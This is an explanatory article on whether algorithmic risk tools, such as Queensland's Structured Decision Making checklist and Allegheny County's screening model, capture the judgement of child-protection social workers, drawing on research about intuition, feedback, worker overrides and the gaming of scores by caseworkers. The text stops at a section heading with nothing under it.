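# Can algorithmic tools capture the judgement of frontline social workers?

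## What frontline social workers judge, and how tools try to help

Frontline social workers deal directly with people in difficulty and decide how their agency will respond. In child protection, which supplies most of the evidence on this subject, they decide whether to investigate a report that a child may be at risk, whether to offer the family help, and whether to seek the child's removal into foster care or other custody. Researchers and agencies have built formal aids for these decisions for about forty years. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) surveys such aids in American child welfare, going back as far as PLACECON, a 1986 program that advised on where to place a child. Supporters expect these aids to make decisions more accurate and consistent. Critics reply that a good worker knows things about a family that no form or database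 holds. Both may be right, so it matters what the worker knows and whether that knowledge improves the decision.

### From hotline call to removal

Suppose a teacher in an American county calls the child abuse hotline about a six-year-old boy who has a bruise on his arm and has worn the same clothes to school all week. The call is a referral. A call screener, who never meets the boy, writes down the teacher's account and looks up the family in the agency's records. The screener then decides, usually with a supervisor, whether to send someone (screening in) or take no further action (screening out).

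If the screener and supervisor screen the call in, an investigator visits the home, sees the kitchen and bedrooms, talks to the boy away from his parents, and phones the school and the doctor. The investigator learns more at first hand than anyone else in the process, but only part of it reaches the casenotes, the free-text record workers keep on a family. The investigator and a supervisor then decide whether to close the case, offer services or seek removal. For removal they need a court order, although in an emergency the hearing may come some days after the child is removed. The judge relies largely on what the worker has written and can defend in court.

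English law sets out the thresholds in words. *THE SAAF STUDY* (Macdonald, Lewis and colleagues, 2014) summarises the two that matter most, both from the Children Act 1989. Section 17 gives councils a general duty towards children "in need", for instance those whose health or development will probably suffer without services. Section 47 requires councils to make enquiries when they have reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. Under the Act, the worker decides what counts as "reasonable" and "significant" in each family.

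### Context, culture and intuition

One thing a worker adds is context, the facts about this family, this caller or this moment that change what the other facts mean. Collins and Daly (2011), in *Decision making and social work in Scotland*, shadowed two teams and interviewed nine social workers about how they reach decisions. When asked what counted as evidence, the workers mostly named details of the case, such as earlier case histories, police reports and their own observations, and few mentioned research. One member of the children's team warned against the "set response", in which a worker hears "domestic abuse", remembers the last such case and does the same again. That label can cover both a family whose violent partner has moved abroad and a family whose violent partner still has a key to the home.

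Cultural knowledge concerns a community's norms, kinship and history. A boy who sleeps at his aunt's house five nights a week may have parents who have stopped looking after him, or his family may be one in which several adults normally share childcare. A worker who does not know the community can easily mistake one for the other. A worker can also make too much allowance for culture. Macdonald and colleagues list "cultural relativism", by which they mean holding different cultures to different standards, among the known biases in child protection assessments.

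Intuition is harder to observe. Kleipoedszus (2024), in *Knowledge Strategies for making Safeguarding decisions in Social Work*, asked 24 social workers to think aloud as they worked through written cases, including a baby with injuries and a teenager who self-harmed. They cited evidence and made interim claims about it, but seldom backed a claim with theory or their own experience. Compared with experienced workers, novices more often stated the general reason linking evidence to a claim. Experienced workers may no longer need to state that reason, or some of them may not have had a good one, and a transcript is not enough to tell which.

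A written case also leaves out much of what intuition relies on. An investigator may feel uneasy after a visit because a girl glanced at her mother before every answer, and may never realise why. Collins and Daly quote Eileen Munro, who later led a government review of child protection in England, as saying that social workers' use of their practice wisdom tends to be "personal and private", which makes it hard for them to account for what they do.

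### What goes into a tool and what comes out

A checklist instrument uses a fixed rule to combine a worker's ratings of set items into a risk level. The California Family Risk Assessment, which the Children's Research Center developed in 1998, has twenty items, ten about future abuse and ten about future neglect. *Detection of unsafety in families with parental and/or child developmental problems* (van der Put, Hermanns and colleagues, 2016) describes the scoring. The worker adds up each set of ten, cut-off points turn each total into a rating of low, moderate, high or very high, and the family gets the higher of the two ratings. The worker may override the result only upwards. They can raise it by one level if a supervisor agrees, or straight to "very high" if the case has a feature that the agency has listed in advance. The result still depends on human judgement, because workers must decide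 how to answer each item.

Some checklists, called consensus-based instruments, use items that experts have agreed on. Actuarial instruments use items that statisticians chose because they were associated with bad outcomes in past cases. Structured clinical judgement tools list what to consider and leave the conclusion to the worker. The framework that Macdonald and colleagues set out to test in six English councils works much like these tools. The worker rates 55 items and then, without adding up the ratings, makes three overall judgements about the harm so far, the risk of more harm, and the prospects of successful intervention.

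A predictive risk model usually does not use the worker's assessment. Its builders take several years of administrative records and choose a target, the recorded outcome the model will predict, such as removal within two years. They then fit a formula that relates the rest of the record to that outcome. When a new referral arrives, the software calculates a score from the family's records. In the United States, the data came largely from a federal programme, begun in 1995, that helped states pay for electronic case management. Saxena and colleagues found a steep rise after 1995 in regression models, which weight each factor and add them up. Of the 50 publications they reviewed, 30 used children's traumatic experiences as a predictor and only one used any characteristic of the caseworker. They also criticise the field for neglecting casenotes.

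An agency can give a language model the case notes on a family, or the transcript of a home visit, and ask for a summary, a draft assessment or an opinion on the risk. Unlike the other tools, a language model doesn't need a fixed list of items or columns, so it can work with whatever someone has written down or recorded. Its answer may vary with the wording of the request.

Studies of these tools often report two measures of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a tool ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Coin-tossing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Van der Put and colleagues followed 491 Rotterdam families for six months after their assessment with the California instrument and obtained an AUC of 0.693, which means that the family with the outcome scored higher in about 69 of every 100 such pairs. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and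 observed rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 percent of the cases it puts at 20 percent will turn out to have the outcome. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would not change the ranking, and hence the AUC, but every risk would be half what it should be. Calibration also tends to fail where the outcome is more or less common than in the population used to fit the model.

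### Tacit knowledge and the three obstacles

The usual name for the worker's unspoken knowledge, "tacit knowledge", comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he began by observing that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. A witness choosing from police pictures of noses, eyes and mouths may produce a fair likeness, but she still cannot explain how she matched the pictures to her memory. Polanyi argued that we rely on the details while attending to the whole they make up, and that we can lose the whole if we turn to inspect the details. On this view, the investigator relies on a glance, a tone of voice and the state of a room while attending to the impression they create that a child is afraid.

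Three obstacles make it hard for a tool to hold such knowledge, and they have different remedies. People often conflate them by citing Polanyi as if he had shown that no tool could ever hold it.

One is that nobody recorded the fact. If the girl's glance at her mother never entered the file, no method of analysis can recover it. Better recording is the only cure, and it can capture more than one might expect. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, point out that anyone can code what a document contains, and that a formula can include a skilled clinician's rating like any other item. Patient questioning may even draw out knowledge that experts cannot volunteer. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit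 who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how. By asking them about particular incidents, researchers identified a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the reverse of the signs in adults. A follow-up project confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and produced a training course for newcomers.

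Another obstacle is that nobody can state the rule behind a social worker's judgement. This is the problem Polanyi described, and a program can avoid it by learning from examples. A small child learns to tell dogs from cats without a definition of either, and a program can do the same from enough labelled pictures. Given the facts and outcomes of many past cases, a program can fit a pattern that no social worker could have written out, though it can use only the facts that were recorded.

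The last obstacle is that models predict something other than what workers care about. An agency wants to prevent harm but seldom observes it directly, so model builders use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for harm, such as the child's removal from home. Van der Put and colleagues used any new report of maltreatment to the Dutch reporting centre, verified or not, because verification often took longer than their six months of follow-up. Such reports miss some harm and include cases where there was none. Workers also ask questions that can't be answered with either proxy, such as whether this mother could cope if someone helped her with the rent. In the review by Saxena and colleagues, 28 of the 50 publications predicted the risk of future maltreatment, while five looked at what makes a placement succeed. Training a model on more examples doesn't solve this problem, because it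 only improves the forecast of the proxy.

### The case against trusting intuition

Leaving out part of what workers know is a fault in a tool only if that knowledge improves decisions. The psychologist Paul Meehl tested this in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which collected about 20 studies comparing professionals' forecasts with those of a simple formula or table, on questions such as who would break parole or do well at college. By Grove and Meehl's later account, the formula did as well or better in every study. In a 1943 study they describe, counsellors predicted new college students' grades using an interview, personality scores and an eight-page form on each student, while an equation used only an aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors predicted women's grades as well as the equation did, but men's grades less well.

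Grove and Meehl later reported on 136 studies, in which some of the professionals were social workers. The formula was clearly ahead in 64, the two methods were about equal in 64, and the professionals were clearly ahead in 8. They counted a method as clearly ahead if the gap was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, found that the formula was about 10 percent more accurate on average. The professionals' training and experience made little difference. In most of the studies they had all the information used in the formula and more, which counts against the view that extra knowledge must eventually lead to better predictions. A partial answer is that such comparisons can score only recorded outcomes, so they have no bearing on the problem of the target.

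The advantage of statistics is less clear in child protection itself. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* (Zhu, Pan and Zhao, 2025) pooled 28 studies of 27 tools and found an average AUC of 0.686. Actuarial tools reached 0.662 and consensus-based ones 0.580, as one would expect from the older literature. But structured clinical judgement tools, which leave the final decision to the professional, did better than either. A 2017 meta-analysis by van der Put's group had ranked actuarial tools first. Both analyses compare tools with each other, so neither shows how workers do without one.

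Social workers are also criticised for inconsistency. Two workers who give the same child different risk ratings cannot both be right. Among the 24 social workers in Kleipoedszus's study, novices, competent practitioners and experts differed markedly in how they rated the risk in written cases and in what they proposed to do. Those who valued tradition and security focused more on family dynamics, while those more open to change focused more on abuse. The sample is small, and two sensible people may well choose different ways to help the same family. But individuals are also inconsistent in their own judgements. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, who had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality test scores and then fitted a formula to each clinician that imitated how they weighted the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the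 clinicians they imitated. Their only advantage was that they applied the same weights every time.

### Broken legs and late feedback

Meehl himself gave the best-known exception. In his example, an equation gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday, but the researcher then learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. It would be foolish to keep relying on the equation. Formulas leave out such facts because each is rare, but together they may affect many cases. In child protection, for example, if the man the caller accuses went to prison last week, a score based on his history with the family overstates the immediate danger from him.

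Grove and Meehl use simple arithmetic to warn against applying the example too broadly. Suppose that, for a yes-or-no outcome, the worker and the formula disagree in a share *d* of cases, and the worker is right in a share *q* of those disagreements. They score the same where they agree, so the worker's accuracy exceeds the formula's by *d*(2*q* − 1), which is positive only if *q* is above one half. Since professionals are not in general more accurate than formulas, their departures from the formula cannot in general be right more often than wrong.

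Some overrides can still be good. Suppose a worker and a formula disagree in 20 of 100 cases. In five of them the worker has noticed a true broken leg and is right four times. In the other fifteen the worker has weighed the usual facts unevenly and is right five times. The worker is therefore right in 9 of the 20, two fewer than the formula. A worker who followed the formula except in those five cases would beat it by three. Grove and Meehl accept this possibility but recommend overriding the formula only when both the fact and its bearing on the outcome are beyond dispute. "He is in prison" would meet that threshold, but "She seemed evasive" would not. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether such overrides improve accuracy. Testing this requires a trial in which workers decide both with and without the score.

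Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who judged a burning building correctly in seconds. They nonetheless agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Confidence doesn't help distinguish good intuitions from bad ones, since people feel just as sure of both.

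Child protection meets the first condition in part. An average AUC of 0.686 suggests that the cues on forms and in files are weak, although those a worker picks up on a home visit may be stronger. It does much worse on feedback. A screener who screens out a call hears of the family again only if someone calls again, perhaps a year later and to a different screener. An investigator who removes a child never finds out what would have happened at home. Some of the feedback may also mislead. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a physician who had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and who checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them. Following the psychologist Robin Hogarth, Kahneman and Klein call such environments "wicked", and Kleipoedszus applies the term to social work.

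Social workers may still have good intuitions about some parts of their work. Kahneman and Klein think it normal for professionals to be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Investigators who try to get a frightened child to talk find out within minutes whether it worked. They do this hundreds of times over a career and could well become expert at it. But they get almost no feedback on their forecasts of what will happen to the child over two years.

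A formula should do better than a person on weak cues, by Kahneman and Klein's reasoning, because it applies them consistently. But they also set conditions for formulas, including a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and circumstances that will not soon change. Poor feedback therefore hurts the model as well as the worker. If a screener turns away a call about a child who is later harmed, and nobody reports the harm, the database used to train the next model will list that child as safe.

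## Queensland: how workers used a risk checklist

The Australian state of Queensland adopted Structured Decision Making (SDM) after public inquiries into its child protection system. SDM is a set of forms from the Children's Research Center, the American organisation that developed the California checklist. From 2006, investigators across Queensland had to complete its risk form. Philip Gillingham, a social work researcher, studied how workers used the forms. Jenkins and Tilbury (2024), in *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment*, later followed 17,851 children for a year after the state investigated their families in 2018.

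### How the forms produce a risk level

SDM has a separate form for each decision. At intake, the worker checks whether the referral meets the criteria for screening in and then works out how quickly someone must visit. The investigator completes a safety assessment, which covers immediate danger, and then a risk evaluation, which covers the chance of abuse or neglect over the longer term. The two can differ, as when a girl is safe tonight because her violent stepfather is in hospital but is at high risk over the next year. If the case stays open, other forms cover the strengths and needs of the parents and children.

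Jenkins and Tilbury list 28 items on Queensland's risk form. Eight count towards both an abuse score and a neglect score, including the parent's criminal record and any abuse in the parent's own childhood. Ten count only towards abuse and ten only towards neglect. The worker can look up some answers, such as the number of previous investigations, but has to judge others, such as whether a parent is "domineering" or gives too little emotional support. As on other actuarial checklists, an item can count without being a cause of abuse. For instance, earlier intervention with the household raises the score, although help from an agency is unlikely to cause abuse.

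As in California, the higher of the two results, for abuse and neglect, set the risk level, which in Queensland was low, moderate or high. The abuse score ran from −1 to 14 and the neglect score from 0 to 13. The recommendation was to intervene if the rating was high and to close the case if it was low or moderate. After completing the form, workers still had to decide whether the child needed protection, and they could override the rating in either direction, whereas California's workers could only raise it.

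One answer can make a large difference to the result, as this invented example shows. Kelly has a four-year-old son and a ten-month-old baby, and a neighbour has reported that the children often go hungry. The table gives a six-item version of the neglect scale with made-up points and cut-offs: 0 to 2 is low, 3 or 4 is moderate, and 5 or more is high.

| Item | What the investigator knows | Points |
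|---|---|---|
| Current report alleges neglect | Yes | 1 |
| Previous investigations | One, two years ago | 1 |
| Youngest child under two | Yes | 1 |
| Parent abused or neglected as a child | Yes, by Kelly's account | 1 |
| Housing physically unsafe | No | 0 |
| Parent had a drug or alcohol problem in the last 12 months | Unclear | 0 or 1 |
| **Total** | | **4 or 5** |

Kelly drank heavily for three weeks after her partner left in the spring. She says she has stopped, and the investigator saw no bottles. One worker calls this a problem within the last 12 months and gives her a score of 5, which is a high rating with a recommendation to intervene. Another calls it a bad few weeks and gives her a 4, which is a moderate rating with a recommendation to close the case. The drinking item also counts towards her abuse score, but only raises it from 1 to 2, and both are low. A manual can define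 "problem" more tightly, but someone must still decide whether three weeks of drinking meets the definition. The score does not show that the answer was in doubt.

### Deciding first, completing the form afterwards

An item like this is also convenient for a worker who has already decided what to do about Kelly. *Child protection practitioners and decision making tools* (Gillingham and Humphreys, 2010) reports an ethnographic study of Queensland's Department of Child Safety, in which researchers observed staff doing their ordinary work. The study covered four SDM forms for intake and investigation, and found that workers did not use them as the designers had intended. In an article on the risk form alone, Gillingham (2009) reported that workers saw it as "just another form to fill in", and concluded that it did not help them decide and so did not direct services to the children most in need.

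Workers were meant to complete the checklist before deciding, but they often decided first and then fitted their answers to the decision, according to *why are changes made in child protection* (2014), a blog's summary of a later article by Gillingham. The reformers had wanted tools to "regulate, standardize and record" frontline decisions, but Gillingham found that the forms had "no discernible impact" on consistency.

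Deciding before filling in the checklist need not do harm. An investigator who believes Kelly's children are in danger but answers honestly and gets a 4 has a reason to think again. If she changes her answer about drinking to get a 5, she loses that reason, and her supervisor sees a decision that a standard checklist appears to support.

The 2018 records fit this account only in part. Workers opened a case for 5.5 percent of children rated low or moderate. We would expect such a low figure if workers who wanted to intervene first made sure of a high rating, but also if they simply followed the form. They opened a case for 38 percent of children rated high. If workers had routinely fitted their answers to their decisions, most of the other 62 percent should have had lower ratings. Some workers may have been unable to lower the rating, because anyone can check the number of previous investigations.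 Others may have seen no need to, because they could decline to open a case anyway.

The ratings did not distinguish well between children who were investigated again and those who were not. In Jenkins and Tilbury's figures, with Indigenous and other children combined, the state reinvestigated 28.5 percent of children rated high and 19.5 percent of the rest within 12 months. Treated as a two-level score (high or not), the rating has an AUC of about 0.56, with ties counting half. The full point score might do somewhat better.

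Judged by the same outcome, the workers seem to have improved on the form. They departed from it for 28 percent of children and were right, in Grove and Meehl's sense, in 61 percent of those cases. That is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears, because only 23 percent of the children had a new investigation. Anyone who closes many more cases than the form advises will therefore tend to score better, and closing every case would have been right 77 percent of the time. A new investigation is also a poor test of a decision to help, because if a worker opens a case and the help succeeds, no new investigation follows and the decision counts as an error.

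The form's modest predictive power came mostly from the agency's own files and very little from the worker's impressions in the home. Of the children whom the state investigated again, 60.1 percent had two or more previous investigations on file, compared with 46.7 percent of the others. But workers had noted poor physical care for 6.5 percent of the first group and 8.1 percent of the second, and a parent who justified abuse or neglect for 5.3 percent and 7.1 percent. Workers may have misjudged these families, acted on what they saw and so prevented another investigation, or ticked the box to support a decision they had already made.

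### Do checklists hold back expertise?

Gillingham's larger worry, set out in *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), was that the forms may impair workers' professional development. New workers found the forms most useful, because they lacked the experience to know what to do without them. But a novice who learns which answers lead to which level may get less practice at working out why a family is in trouble, and may go on needing the form. Gillingham asks in the subtitle whether agencies are "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes". He thought much depends on how an organisation regards its tools in relation to its workers' own expertise. The workers in the study thought higher education would improve decisions more than the forms had.

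Defenders of checklists reply that these tools classify risk better than the alternatives. Jenkins and Tilbury cite two of the studies behind this view, Baird and Wagner's 2000 comparison and the 2017 meta-analysis by van der Put's group. In both, actuarial checklists performed better than consensus-based ones, as Zhu and colleagues also found later. On unaided judgement, a research report for England's Department for Education cites a 2008 study in which child protection assessments were "only slightly better than guessing".

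Researchers on both sides had a stake in the answer. Baird was affiliated with the organisation that developed and marketed the SDM checklist. Gillingham had already published a critique of the whole approach, *Risk assessment in child protection: Problem rather than solution?* (2006). Jenkins and Tilbury also point out that actuarial tools have an advantage only in predicting further contact with child protection agencies, which is a proxy for maltreatment.

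Still, the two claims are compatible. Accuracy studies test how well a score sorts families, but not whether it changes decisions or how workers develop. In Queensland, the scores seem to have changed few decisions. Gillingham's fieldwork addresses both questions, but it had no matching group of workers without forms, so the damage to expertise remains a plausible inference that nobody has measured.

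The size of the loss would depend on the skill. A checklist can do little damage to investigators' skill at long-range forecasting, because they have little chance to acquire it anyway. But they learn other skills by practice, such as calming a hostile father, and they lose some of that practice when they spend time on forms instead of with families.

Gillingham, Harnett and colleagues (2017), in *Decision Making in Child and Family Welfare*, interviewed 30 frontline practitioners in three non-government agencies in Queensland. They used a range of tools and practice frameworks and found them supportive. Their agencies did not have the state's power to remove a child, so less depended on any one answer on a form.

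### When the score has consequences of its own

Queensland workers could fill in the risk form and then ignore it, but caseworkers in Wisconsin had less freedom to do so. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months at a child welfare agency that served about 900 families and 1,300 children. They attended 55 meetings, carried out 20 interviews and studied four algorithms in daily use. One was Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), an assessment on which a caseworker rates a child's difficulties and abilities. These ratings were used in decisions about where children lived and how much foster parents were paid.

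That gives workers a different reason to adjust an answer. Suppose a foster mother is close to giving up care of a boy who wakes screaming every night, and a higher needs score would bring her more money. His caseworker might well rate his sleep problems as severe when "moderate" would be just as defensible. The higher rating may help the boy, but it makes the score a less accurate record of his condition.

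Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, drew on two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency. They found that faults in the algorithms led to inconsistent and unreliable decisions, and that caseworkers, already short of time, had to do extra "repair work" to get cases and procedures back on track. They credit one simple tool with better outcomes. It kept caseworkers' own decisions at the centre, within a trauma-informed approach, but the agency had to invest a great deal before workers could use it properly.

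### What adjusted answers do to later models

An adjusted answer stays in the database long after the case closes. Developers periodically use local administrative records to revise the SDM checklist, and other developers use such records to build predictive risk models.

Suppose that 100 mothers have each had a spell of drinking as ambiguous as Kelly's. Investigators feel uneasy about 50 of the families, for reasons they never write down, and decide to intervene. They tick "yes" on the drinking item for those 50 mothers and "no" for the rest. In a model trained on these records, the drinking item will perfectly predict intervention, although the drinking was the same in both groups. If a second office adopts the model and its workers tick "yes" for all 100 such mothers, the model will flag all 100, twice as many as the first office's investigators thought needed help.

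The problem remains if the model's target is a later outcome. If the interventions worked, the 50 families with a "yes" will have fewer new reports, and the model will score drinking as harmless or even protective. If frequent visits instead led professionals to notice and report more, drinking will look more dangerous than it was. Software that recorded every change to an answer, and when it was made, would at least let analysts find the forms that workers altered after seeing the score, but it would not catch a worker who knew the scoring well enough to get the desired level on the first attempt.

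*Using family network data in child protection services*, which presents a predictive risk model, warns of a "self-reinforcing feedback loop" when a model relies on earlier decisions about the same family. The model's builders left out previous referrals partly for this reason. Doing the same in Queensland would have made the checklist noticeably worse at predicting new investigations, since the number of previous investigations was more closely associated with a new investigation than any other item.

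### What Queensland uses now

Queensland has dropped the risk form but kept other parts of SDM. The department reviewed the form in 2021 in response to research by Jenkins and Tilbury. A news report, *Queensland child safety department ditches 'racially biased' screening tool* (2022), covered the decision to drop it. Among children with no new investigation, the form had wrongly classed 48.9 percent of Indigenous children as high risk, compared with 31.7 percent of other children.

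Under Queensland Child Safety's current policy, *Structured Decision Making* (SDM), staff are to use three SDM forms alongside their professional judgement: the safety assessment and the strengths and needs assessments for children and for parents. In *Structured Decision Management needs to be abolished*, O'Connell (2024) overstated what the state had done by reporting that other Australian governments wanted to copy its move to "abolish" the system. The current policy took effect on 10 April 2025 and is due for review in April 2027. Further changes may follow, as the Queensland Government (2026) announced wide reforms in July 2026 after another inquiry into child protection.

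New South Wales made a similar choice in September 2024, when it replaced its SDM risk assessment with an interim "Family Based Assessment" but kept the SDM safety assessment, according to NSW DCJ's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Oregon instead adopted SDM in 2022. After a senator raised concerns about racial bias, the state replaced the predictive algorithm its hotline screeners had been using with SDM, according to a report from the Pulitzer Center. The inspiration for that algorithm had come from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

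## Allegheny County: what call screeners know that the risk score does not

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents, gave its hotline screeners a predictive risk model in August 2016. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool was the first automated model of its kind in child protection, and its designers later built others for counties in Colorado. Queensland's investigators had to rate a family item by item, whereas in Allegheny software calculates a score from 1 to 20 using the family's records in county databases. Screeners supply few answers themselves, so they can't easily adjust them to get the score they want, but the score also reflects very little of what the caller has just told them.

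### From county records to a score

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every referral that alleges abuse as the state defines it. Screeners use the tool for the rest, most of which allege neglect. These made up 85 percent of the referrals examined in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

According to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the tool's builders used nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with some 800 facts that the county already held when each call came in. These facts cover earlier referrals, contact with courts and jails, and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. Race is not among the predictors.

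The first version of the risk score combined two models, as Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) explain in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. One predicted whether someone would report a screened-out child again within two years, and the other whether a screened-in child would enter foster care in that time. Each model scored every child in the referral, and the screener saw only the highest score. If one sibling scored 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and the other scored 10 and 3, the screener saw 15.

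In November 2018 the county introduced a second version of the tool, which no longer forecast new reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Since then the tool has predicted whether a court will order a child's removal within two years. The second version also stopped using records of public benefits and began using birth records and broad categories of allegation. A third version followed in 2019, after a change in the available data, and Rittenhouse and colleagues describe it as the most recent.

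The county attaches default decisions to the extreme scores. Under the rules in its 2024 summary, if a household with a child under 16 scores 18 to 20, the software shows a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of the number and defaults to screening the referral in. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, it shows a low-risk notice and defaults to screening the referral out. In all other cases the screener sees the number and no default applies. Supervisors make the final decision and may override either default, but they must explain in writing why they are screening out a high-risk referral. From August 2016 to May 2018, 29.3 percent of children fell under the mandatory screen-in rule, and supervisors screened out 21 percent of those children. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

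Published accounts differ on when the screener sees the risk score. According to Cheng and colleagues, screeners made a recommendation first and then ran the tool. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) write in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* that screeners used the score to reach their recommendation. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. They later watched the same screener switch from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, although it was too low to trigger the mandatory rule.

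### What screeners learn from the call

Both papers come from the same research team, which visited the hotline office in July 2021. The researchers spent about 37 hours with nine screeners and four supervisors, watched them handle 32 calls, and asked them to think aloud as they decided.

One screener described a family whose high score seemed to come mainly from the records of the father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers saw no other sign of immediate danger and overrode the tool. The father's absence is a broken leg in Meehl's sense, because it was indisputable and clearly relevant to the child's safety. Cheng and colleagues watched another screener handle a referral with the maximum score of 20 for a child who was already in custody, so investigating whether the child was safe at home would have served little purpose.

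The county could record facts like these. The tool counts the adults in a referral and uses their histories, but does not account for how each adult is related to the child. A box for whether an adult lives with the child, or ever sees the child, would have covered the case of the father in jail. It would not settle every case, because screeners don't always know the answer. One screener wondered about fathers whose records raise a score although they have not seen the child for years.

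Callers' motives are harder to record. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute, and each call adds to the family's history and tends to raise the score. Screeners called these "retaliation reports" and often discounted them. They also discounted calls they attributed to cultural misunderstanding, such as a caller's alarm at the way a family speaks to its children. But a father who calls out of spite may still be telling the truth about his former wife's home. A screener who discounts his call is making an inference about him, which Grove and Meehl would not have accepted as grounds for overriding a formula.

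Details of the call could also raise a screener's concern. In one case the tool gave a low score, but workers screened the referral in because the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, so its score could not reflect any danger from the relative. Since 2018 the tool has used the type of allegation, but only as a choice from a fixed list with entries such as "Neglect" and "Parent/Child Conflict". One entry can cover allegations of very different severity, such as a shouting match about homework and a threat with a knife.

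Screeners sometimes disagreed with the score for reasons other than information the model lacked. Cheng and colleagues describe a referral about a single mother of four, with a middling score of 11. The caller alleged drug use, some of the children had serious dental problems, and there had been a truancy report a month earlier. The screener recommended an investigation because of the combination, and said one or two of these factors would not have been enough. The dental problems were new information, but much of this judgement involved weighing familiar facts against each other, which formulas usually do more consistently than people.

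Callers can also be wrong, which can mislead a screener who relies on the call alone. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the visiting researchers, describes a relative's report that a couple's house was filthy, that both parents were taking cocaine, and that they had left their one-year-old alone. A worker who visited found that the house was clean and the mother had been sober for a year, though the father said he was using drugs again.

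### Guessing how the tool works

The county publishes detailed documentation on the tool, but told its own screeners little about the model so that they could not manipulate it. Queensland's experience suggests this fear was reasonable. The screeners worked it out for themselves. They would look through a family's history and "gamble on what this score's gonna be", as one told Kawakami and colleagues. Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed.

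Many of the call screeners' guesses about the score were right. They believed that previous referrals, younger children and more adults raised it, which is generally true. But they also believed that larger families always scored higher, when the number of children has a negative weight. A screener who discounts a high score because there are five children in the house is therefore correcting in the wrong direction. One screener said that the allegation made no difference, then reran a case with new allegations of neglect and drug use and saw the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data.

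Keeping the score's workings secret did not easily remove the fear that workers would game it. One worker knew that the type of allegation affected the score, and avoided entering too many allegations when they might raise it unfairly. As in Queensland, what workers record about a call then depends partly on the score they expect.

Workers sometimes followed the tool when they disagreed with it, so the number of overrides understates how often they disagreed. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode the mandatory rule, and several workers believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides. Some said they had screened in families against their own judgement. Others found it tedious to explain overrides in writing, and had stopped giving feedback because the only replies they got were explanations of why the score was right.

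Newer staff may rely on the score more. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Gillingham's worry about expertise would predict this pattern, but so would newcomers sensibly using help that veterans were too proud to take. How closely decisions follow the score cannot show which explanation is right.

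### Immediate safety or removal within two years

Screeners told the researchers they were trying to find out whether a child was safe now. They asked callers whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds, and whether anyone in the house was drunk or violent. The tool predicts whether a court will remove the child within two years. A long family history may be a better guide to the next year than an empty fridge, which affects the child tonight.

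The designers expected screeners to focus on the immediate allegation and wanted the score to add a longer view. But screeners had no guidance on how to combine the two. Queensland had a separate form for each, while an Allegheny screener had to weigh both in a single decision about whether to send someone.

Some workers rejected removal from home as the outcome to predict. One pointed out that the county's own involvement raises the chance of removal, because "we're the only ones that can remove the children". Others said that children often enter foster care after a conflict with their parents, without any abuse, and that many children in danger never enter it. A supervisor gave the example of a 15-year-old with a long history in county systems, who may get a high score when the only complaint is that he skips school.

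Other workers found the score useful, mostly when they were undecided or short of time. One said it helped with reports of a dirty house, where a screener might mistake a difference in values for a risk to the child, or make too much allowance for that difference. Mid-range scores helped least, and workers generally disregarded them.

The target does have some connection with physical harm. Cheng and colleagues cite a validation study by the tool's builders in which children with higher scores on the second version were treated in hospital for injuries at higher rates. Hospitals make those records, so the child protection agency's own decisions to remove children cannot fully explain the link.

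### When the tool showed the wrong scores

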